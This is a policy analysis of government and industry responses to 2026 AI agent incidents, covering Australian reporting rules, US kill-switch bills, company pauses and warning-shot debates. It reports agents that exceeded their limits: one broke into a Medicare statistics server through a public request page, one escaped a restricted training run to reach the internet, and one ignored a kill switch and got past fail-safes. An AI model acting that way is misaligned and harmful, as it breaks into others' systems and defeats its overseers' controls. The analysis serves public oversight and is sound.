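Australia has come closest to having a company accept a new rule without admitting that it broke an existing one. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI described the access as unintentional, apologised, and told parliament that it would welcome a law requiring it to report such incidents. The government promised a law in November but has not yet introduced a bill, so AI companies in Australia have no new legal duties as a result of the breach.

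### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that the company normally puts on its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data.

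The agent had found it could send instructions to the server, without an account or password, through the page where the public requests statistics. It read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor for personal privacy but still serious, and that the agent also got into three other systems.

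OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the government on September 10, in an email to an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, first saw the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

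| Period in 2026 | Length | Reason for the delay | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed the breach | Security controls during development |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | A reporting deadline |
| September 10 to about September 19 | 9 days | Officials were checking the report and passing it on | Clearer procedures inside government |

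The government was angriest about the second delay. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of press reports, adds that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company gave formal notice. OpenAI's security team knew of the breach by then, although this does not establish that Altman did. But a reporting deadline would have shortened only about a third of the 92 days between the break-in and the prime minister's office hearing of it, because OpenAI had not noticed the breach during the rest.

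### What OpenAI apologised for

OpenAI wrote in a September 29 apology, quoted by Bot Mutiny: "We also should have handled our response better." Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry for the agents' access to government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company conceded to the inquiry that its first responses "fell short". Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, reports that Altman had also acknowledged problems with OpenAI's protocols when he spoke to Albanese.

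In these statements, OpenAI concedes a lot about how it handled the breach but much less about why it happened. It attributed the break-in to a misaligned model. Nordic leaders drew the same distinction after the 2004 tsunami, when they admitted errors in the rescue without taking responsibility for the tsunami itself. The distinction is less convincing here because OpenAI had built the model and set it to work without the usual safeguards. Apologizing for the access falls short of conceding that the company was negligent in allowing it.

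In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them. The Saudi newspaper Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي* also reports that Australia had refused both companies an exemption from copyright law for training their models and had told them to negotiate licences. The companies therefore had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the government, though nobody has shown that this influenced their evidence.

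OpenAI also had little reason to fear that supporting a new law would be used against it in a prosecution. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law. That may be right, but no investigation has tested it, and Albanese avoided the question when a journalist asked whether this was why OpenAI had escaped charges.

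OpenAI was under heavy pressure, a reporting duty was a small burden, and accepting one barely raised the company's chance of being held at fault. Under the earlier inequality, this is a fairly easy case, like the seals on Tylenol bottles.

### What the rapid review recommended

The government ordered a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Terms of Reference*, published on September 24, covered whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were fit for an AI-driven cyber incident. They also called for recommendations on reporting, the duties of AI companies, penalties and the security of government networks, but not for a finding on whether OpenAI was at fault.

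The review therefore had a similar purpose to an air-accident investigation, but it was much less independent. Services Australia, whose website had the flaw and whose staff had overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half, took part in the review. The government then published the 18 recommendations without the findings. Albanese suggested that it withheld the report for national security reasons. Marles claimed that the report showed the country had "really good cybersecurity protections", but the public can't check that claim, and the agency's website had accepted commands from an outsider.

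Albanese announced on November 10 that the government accepted all 18 recommendations, but accepting several of the most important ones commits it only to considering a measure. Recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". A government can accept that recommendation in full, consider such reporting and then reject it.

In this case, ministers went further than the review asked. They announced that companies would have to report incidents quickly, but they have not set a deadline.

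Recommendation 4 is for the government to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, similar to the "limited use" rules Australia introduced in 2024. Under those rules, a company that tells the national cyber agency about an attack has some assurance that regulators will not use that information to penalise it, though they can still act on evidence they obtain elsewhere. Pilots who report mistakes to NASA get comparable protection. Such protection would be more generous to an AI company, since the company may know far more about its failures than any regulator could discover alone.

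A company that loses the protection by reporting late has a reason to report on time, but one that gets it whatever it reports might disclose its own negligence mainly to keep that information out of a regulator's case. HeadTopics expects companies that report promptly to receive some protection from penalties, but *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, points out that the government's announcement did not address limited-use protection.

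### A crime of failing to prevent

Recommendation 8, potentially the most demanding, asks officials to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both. A company would commit the new offence if it was responsible for developing a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

Australia has used a similar design for foreign bribery since 2024. If someone acting for a company bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the directors knew.

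This approach would solve a problem that AI agents create for computer-crime laws, which generally apply to a person who knowingly gained access without permission. When an agent breaks into a website during a research task, there may be no such person. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, alluded to this when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

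Under a failure-to-prevent law, the company could still blame the model, but that would not end the case, because the court would ask what precautions the company had taken. Relevant evidence would include admissions like OpenAI's that it had not run its existing monitoring system on the Hugging Face tests. The offence would therefore make fault relevant again for future incidents. Legislators rarely apply a new crime to past conduct, so a company can support the law today without conceding anything about last June.

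Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks a threat of this kind is necessary and wants AI company executives to be criminally liable. He told the Guardian that the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". But a company convicted of failing to prevent harm would normally pay a fine too, so the law would not meet his objection unless it also applied to executives.

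### How much of this is law?

As of early December 2026, none of the new measures is in force.

| Measure | Position in Australia |
|---|---|
| Safety and security duties for AI companies | Announced, with no draft bill, starting date or threshold |
| A regulator that can impose "significant penalties" | Announced, to be part of bills that officials are still writing |
| Rapid reporting of incidents | Announced, with no deadline specified |
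| Protection for companies that report | Accepted as something to explore |
| A failure-to-prevent offence | Accepted as something to consider |

The Australian government plans to publish more details by the end of 2026 and introduce legislation in 2027. The AI safety regulator will depend on that legislation (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

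The proposal covers "frontier AI", the government's term for the most capable models available. Their developers would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents, publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated rules. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the controls would apply at every stage of development and deployment. This matters because the agent that entered the Medicare portal, like those that attacked Hugging Face, was not a public product.

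Australia would apply these duties to companies that want to operate there. That would give it some power over an American laboratory, which could otherwise ignore Australian rules on what it does inside its own data centres. How much power would depend on what the company would lose by leaving and on whether Australia had inspectors who understood the models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find such inspectors and how anyone would know they were competent.

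Justin Allen of the security company Huntress welcomed the plan, saying that rapid reporting and independent testing are already expected of any well-run organisation. He meant to support the government, but his remark is awkward for companies that have not done these things.

### Did the breach change Australia's mind?

IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes how Australia's National AI Plan dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI in December 2025 and relied on existing laws instead. Eleven months later the government was promising mandatory rules and a regulator. The Medicare breach would look like the cause of this reversal if those were the only two dates.

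But Albanese announced in July, two months before his government knew about the breach, that he would seek to legislate national AI standards. Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on August 20, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The committee let members of parliament question OpenAI in October, but it too existed before they heard of the incident.

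The breach probably influenced the content and speed of the plan more than the decision to have one. In Kingdon's terms, the policy was already in preparation when the problem arrived. The emphasis on rapid notification responds to the late email, and the review introduced the failure-to-prevent offence after an incident for which nobody could easily be charged. The opposition welcomed the announcement, which also makes a law more likely. The incident may help the government most next year, when it has to defend specific duties against companies that support them in general.

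Albanese described Australia as a first mover, which may turn out to be true of the criminal offence. But the European Union and several American states already have incident reporting laws.

### What followed in the United States and elsewhere

In the United States, the measures with legal force mostly came before the incidents, while the responses to them have mostly been promises.

| Measure | Date | Who can enforce it | Legal status | Older than the Hugging Face attack? |
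|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | State attorney general | In force | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | State attorney general | Law, effective January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed before the attack | State authorities | Law | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Nobody unless it passes | Federal bill | No |
| OpenAI's pauses | August and September 2026 | OpenAI itself | Voluntary | No |
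| Anthropic's pauses | Announced August 31, 2026 | Anthropic itself | Voluntary | No |
| US-China AI incident channel | Announced September 25, 2026 | The two governments, by diplomacy | Diplomatic arrangement | No |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | Nobody | Voluntary | No |

Existing state laws may still fail to cover a new kind of incident. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, but the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test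 was designed to provoke such deception. California's suit against OpenAI relies on older and much broader laws.

California legislators had also introduced two bills on outside checks in early 2025, before the incidents. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers have a legal defence if they were sued over harm. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. The original version of SB 813 is a particularly clear attempt to trade a precaution for less legal risk, although a lenient certifier could end up protecting a careless developer. The governor can act faster through an executive order such as N-9-26, but such an order directs state agencies and cannot by itself create fines for companies.

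### Pauses and promises

The company pauses had immediate effects, unlike a bill. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of such training on hold until August 28. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and soon announced a much wider pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

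These decisions must have been expensive, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as publicity. But OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and decides when it has met them. Such commitments can also change. In February, before any of these incidents, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A company may sincerely intend to pause and still find a reason not to if it fears losing its place to a rival.

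On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which contains commitments on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, a regulator that could close plants backed the nuclear industry's own inspectors.

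The Federal Trade Commission could enforce such a promise indirectly, by suing a company for deception if it told the public that an independent auditor was checking its models when none was. California already accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its controls. A company could avoid that risk by promising something too vague to be false, or by openly withdrawing from the accord.

The US-China channel is also modest. The two governments agreed on a way to communicate about AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue, which Washington named after "super intelligence" and Beijing after AI. Like the telephone line across the North Pacific in the 1980s, the channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It doesn't require either government to limit what its companies build or to admit that one of its own systems was at fault.

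### A kill switch with an exemption for tests

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require a way to shut down a dangerous AI system. It exempts incidents in structured testing, where the Hugging Face attack began.

The exemption has a sensible purpose. Safety researchers deliberately give models opportunities to misbehave, much as engineers crash-test cars. If a simulated attack inside a sandbox triggered an emergency duty, developers would have a reason to run fewer or milder tests. A test endangers nobody outside the laboratory as long as it stays inside.

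In the July test, OpenAI's agents left the test environment and reached a real company's computers. A well-drafted exemption for structured tests would end at that point, but a developer facing penalties could argue that the whole episode was covered, because the agents were attempting a recognised test of hacking ability throughout. The bill would then excuse the incident that preceded it. The exemption would fit the Medicare agent's behaviour less easily, because that agent was researching health spending.

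A shutdown switch would also have addressed the wrong part of the July failure. OpenAI could already stop its agents, but its staff let the tests continue after the early warnings. They didn't understand what they were seeing, and no rule required them to act on it. A shutdown requirement would help only if it also specified who must use the switch and when.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, Reuters reported. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would apply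 above certain thresholds and override some state laws.

These requests are defensible. As in other industries, a common rule would keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, and a national rule would replace differing state procedures. Thresholds keep small start-ups from needing a large company's compliance department. Anthropic and OpenAI may also believe that their technology is dangerous, as many of their employees do.

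The same facts also fit a less generous reading. A company that helps write a rule can choose duties it already meets. It can also present itself as responsible while a court is deciding whether it was negligent, as OpenAI did when it responded to California's suit by offering to work on industry-wide standards. And large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than smaller competitors can.

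The override of state laws deserves the most suspicion. State laws are currently the main source of AI-specific safety duties for American developers. If Congress replaced them with something weaker, companies could end up with fewer binding constraints than they had before the 2026 incidents. The federal packaging rule of 1982 also overrode state rules, but it required a seal on every bottle. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress let the states keep stricter liability laws. A federal AI law could likewise set a minimum that states may exceed, though companies would then lose some of the uniformity they want.

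So the companies' support for regulation is not enough to show that they want to be bound. Their support would be more persuasive if it extended to duties they do not already meet, with an enforcer that can see their internal tests and penalties large enough to matter to them.

### Congress after the November elections

Information Age describes the American midterm elections in November as something of a referendum on data centres and AI regulation. Albanese concluded that AI companies will lose public support unless communities accept what they are doing. But voters may have had many other reasons for their choices, and people who worry about a data centre's electricity use may not support rules on testing agents.

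The elections have not changed the law by themselves. The newly elected members take their seats in January 2027, and bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then will lapse. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act would then have to reintroduce it, which would give them a chance to rewrite the exemption for tests.

A new bill would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Trump signed the voluntary accord but vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The companies' requests for mandatory rules mean the industry is no longer united against a law, which removes one of the usual obstacles. But the president's objection remains, and an industry that favours a federal law in principle can still oppose the version that would constrain it most.

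## Would a more serious AI incident bring binding limits?

The AI agent incidents of 2026 killed nobody, and most of the laws proposed in response are still drafts. Many people who work on AI safety expect governments to do more after a worse incident. They speak of a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to reveal a greater danger but not so serious that it prevents a response. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in early 2026 that the head of an AI company had privately told him a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can check the remark, but others have argued much the same in public.

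### The debate about warning shots

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI disaster would lead to regulation because people would have a company to blame. After COVID-19, angry people could find only dull institutional failures to blame, whereas after Three Mile Island they could blame the nuclear industry. The nuclear accident may have killed nobody, but the writer thinks the regulation that followed made new American plants too expensive to build. If a famous technology company caused millions of deaths, the writer expects that politicians would compete to condemn it and AI laboratories would face hurdles like those that drug companies face.

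The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before 1979. The argument also reverses the role of blame in many of the earlier cases, where companies accepted a rule because they could blame somebody else. Blaming the company can also lead to a rule, though, because angry legislators can impose one that the company would never have accepted.

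Commenters on the post doubted that the cause would be clear. One imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. In that scenario, some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others suspect terrorists, human hackers or an accident. A year later the evidence suggests the AI was responsible, but the explosion is no longer news. Another commenter feared that Congress would accidentally outlaw some of the best ways to make AI safe.

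COVID-19 is the main evidence for the forecast that a more serious AI incident would not bring binding limits. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares (2022) recalled advising people to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He had hoped for a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Few researchers do this work and no large industry depends on it, but governments kept funding it after the pandemic. Soares expected even less from governments after an AI incident, because AI has enormous commercial interests behind it.

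People who replied to Soares pointed out that governments acted forcefully after September 11, and before the Y2K computer bug could do much damage. One of them, who had worked in Britain during the pandemic, had found policy easy to influence. COVID-19 is also a poor test of what follows a clear accident, because scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory.

In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, calls hoping for a disaster callous and thinks the deaths would probably achieve nothing. In her example, an AI that controls hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital reports a power cut and another a bad software update. Lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators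 discover the cause, many people believe something else or have stopped paying attention.

Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. A commenter on her essay quotes the writer Gwern, who similarly calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible happened, people can disagree about whether the event was a narrow escape or a bug that engineers can fix.

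The reaction to the Hugging Face attack partly supports her. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, an opinion piece, played it down by arguing that most critical infrastructure is physically separate from the internet. That is too reassuring, since hackers cut the power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 after entering through the electricity companies' office networks. But many officials treated the attack as a warning, and the public became alarmed without a disaster. In September, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon brought the risk of human extinction into mainstream politics, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes.

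Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Will there be warning shots?*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive. Any survivable disaster would come from a weaker system, so people might learn the wrong lesson from it. But they allow that politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a smaller AI disaster as an excuse to do so. After September 11, some US officials who already wanted to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq used the attacks in this way, and the United States overthrew it.

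### Four crises and the agreements that followed

Past crises offer some evidence on whether a disaster would lead to an international agreement. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 are useful to compare because they are well documented and had very different results. Four conditions might explain the differences: whether people could clearly trace the harm to its source, whether the harm crossed borders, whether the main governments' interests aligned, and whether a solution was available.

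| Crisis | Clear attribution | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Available solution | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | Little demand for a treaty | Yes, through national regulators | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, to the plant | Yes | Enough for narrow duties | Yes, existing guidelines | Two conventions within five months |
| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Partly | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Yes, limits on chemicals | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
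| COVID-19, from 2020 | No, its origin is disputed | Yes | Weak | Partly | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, without the United States |

The ozone case was the most successful. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted regulation for years, but governments were already negotiating through the United Nations Environment Programme when scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came to support international limits as it developed substitutes. The Montreal Protocol then required countries to cut production.

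Existing institutions also seem to have mattered, since neither the ozone talks nor the Chernobyl conventions had to wait for a new organisation to be created. The response to a smaller accident can also serve as a model later. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, nuclear companies founded a worldwide association whose peer reviews resemble those that American utilities had started after Three Mile Island.

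These four crises can't support much of a forecast. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and four crises can illustrate at most four of those combinations. Political alignment is nearly the same as agreement, so anyone who knows that a treaty followed a crisis will tend to conclude that there was political alignment. The ozone case counts against requiring clear attribution, because scientists had not yet confirmed what caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

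Governments responded to the Fukushima accident with a nonbinding action plan, even though the accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, the source of the radiation was obvious, and the same atomic agency was available.

A serious AI incident could easily cross borders, but people might dispute its cause, the United States and China are rivals, and no AI body has the experience or standing of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An agreement to report incidents therefore seems much more likely than a treaty that limits what companies may build. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the warnings from technology leaders already demand urgent international legal work.

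### Three hypothetical incidents

The following incidents are hypothetical, and the judgements about them are analysis rather than prediction. The incidents differ in whom a company could credibly blame, which affects which rule it would accept.

**A criminal uses a model.** Suppose a gang pays for access to a company's model, gets around its safeguards and uses it to shut down hospital computers in two countries. Several patients die. The company could convincingly blame the gang, much as Tylenol's maker could blame the poisoner, and people would still fear another attack. The company could readily support a rule requiring AI firms to check who uses their most powerful hacking tools, watch for misuse and report it. Blaming the gang would be less convincing if the company's records showed that it had noticed the gang's account and left it open.

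This is probably the easiest of the three rules to pass, but it would not cover a laboratory's own experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar problem if a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. The laboratories could reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better defence against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model, the laboratories could argue that a more intelligent one would have noticed. They might be right about that terrorist, but their remedy would not restrain an agent that acts on its own.

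**An agent escapes from a test.** Suppose an agent taking a company's hacking test gets onto the internet and disables a city's ambulance dispatch system. The company could blame the model, a contractor that set up the test, or the maker of the faulty software that let the agent out. None of these excuses would be very convincing, because the company built the model and ordered the test. After July 2026, it could hardly call such an escape unprecedented. Anthropic has listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in its share sale prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Such a warning makes it harder to claim surprise, though it is too general to prove carelessness in a particular test.

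The natural rule here would set standards for keeping tests isolated, let outsiders inspect the tests, and require staff to stop testing when they see specified warning signs. It would address the danger more directly than identity checks for customers. But the company would have more reason to fight it, because accepting it would look more like admitting fault. The company might offer to help write an industry-wide standard while settling lawsuits without admitting fault. If the deaths caused enough anger, legislators could impose the rule without the company's agreement.

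Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. An unknown person then downloads the model, removes its safeguards and uses it to halt bank payments for three days. The developer can blame that person. Companies that keep their weights private had no part in the attack, so they can blame both. They would probably support compulsory testing or a licence before anyone publishes the weights of a powerful model.

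That rule would mainly bind their competitors, and it would come too late for the model that caused the harm. A government could make websites and cloud companies remove the model, but it couldn't remove the copies on private computers. If the developer were abroad, the government might have no power over it. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* made the broader point that regulation works much better if dangerous AI needs expensive, specialised hardware than if it can run on an old laptop.

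### What would help or hinder a new rule

Several conditions make a binding rule on AI more likely. As in nuclear power, one company's accident could hurt all the others, so every firm has some interest in a common standard. Legislators could start from existing drafts. Leading companies have also asked for national rules, which would make it awkward for them to oppose every bill after a disaster.

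Rivalry between countries could instead make binding limits less likely. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, Americans took it as a warning that they were falling behind. Congress soon put far more money into science and education, and the two countries raced each other into space. A government that saw an AI agent disable a foreign city's emergency services might want a more powerful agent of its own.

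It may also be hard to discover why a model misbehaved. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and could trace the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI developers tend to retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. This is somewhat overstated, since OpenAI did trace some of its agents' behaviour to training, but outsiders could not run their own experiments to check its findings.

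New models also appear faster than most legislatures can act. A law that prescribed a particular test might be out of date before it took effect. Legislators can avoid this by setting a general standard and letting somebody else update the tests, though how well the law works then depends heavily on who updates them.

### Preparing before an incident

California has the most detailed plan. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed the two bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405, and on November 18 he presented recommendations for further laws. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, which is the closest the plan comes to limiting development itself.

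UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a plan under which licensed private bodies would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials could order a developer to halt a dangerous model. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its guidance. The company would not choose the investigator's questions, but one part of the state government would be examining a decision by another.

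Anthropic based its draft federal bill on proposals it has promoted since June. Both plans would let the government stop a model in an emergency, but in different ways.

| | California's recommendations | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| What would justify an order | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk that people will lose control | A risk of death or serious harm to about 50 people, or of $1 billion in damage |
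| Who would decide | State officials, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, on evidence from the Commerce Department |
| Time allowed for reports | 48 hours for critical safety incidents | 72 hours for an outside evaluator who finds such a risk |
| What it still needs | State legislation | An act of Congress |

The threshold concerns a risk to 50 lives, so nobody would have to die first, although the headline of Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) makes it sound very high. A more serious problem is that the process could be too slow. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems over a single weekend, so an evaluator with 72 hours to report might have done so only after the attack was over, and the judge would still have had to hear the evidence. Tom's Hardware also describes the order as blocking a model's release, which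 would not stop an agent that was still in testing.

An order also achieves little if the company can't carry it out. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and got past several fail-safes before someone stopped it manually. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's panel therefore wants developers of large systems to show they can shut those systems down.

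Members of Congress released other plans in November. A trade blog post, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, describes an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A revised FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security and add civil penalties for near misses. Those penalties would discourage the kind of reporting that aviation rules protect, unless they applied only to near misses that a company had hidden.

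An agreed severity scale would help people decide which reports matter. Nuclear regulators have had a seven-level scale since 1990, and Three Mile Island rates a five on it. The scale considers failed safety barriers as well as injuries, so an accident can rank above the lowest levels even if nobody is hurt. An AI scale could record whether an agent left its test environment, entered somebody else's computers or resisted being shut down. Without a shared scale, OpenAI and California's attorney general can cite very different numbers of incidents while counting different things.

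### Who might abuse an emergency?

Kevin Frazier, in the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, worries that governors could use an AI scare to claim too much power. Many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" disaster and let a governor suspend regulations or seize property. During the pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless legislators extended them. These limits came after governors had used the powers. Frazier wants states to define the trigger, scope and duration of AI emergency powers in advance, and to require findings that others can verify.

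California's plan meets some of his concerns. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed, and a developer could ask a court to suspend it. But the trigger is still a matter of judgement. Anthropic's figures look more objective, but applying them before an attack would require predicting whether an agent was likely to harm 50 people or 20. A trigger based on what the agent had already done, such as entering a hospital's network without permission, would be easier to verify.

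On December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" without invoking any legal powers. Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* argues that such language could make people less willing to believe in a real emergency later. That is a reasonable concern about rhetoric, but not a reason to avoid drafting limited powers now, which the article supports discussing.

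Emergency rules could also serve the companies that help write them. Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department the only agency able to seek an order stopping a model, so a state that saw a danger could not act alone. It would also let a company pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence, a condition that is hard to enforce. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they will be invited back. California's panel suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, which would stop companies from choosing lenient ones.
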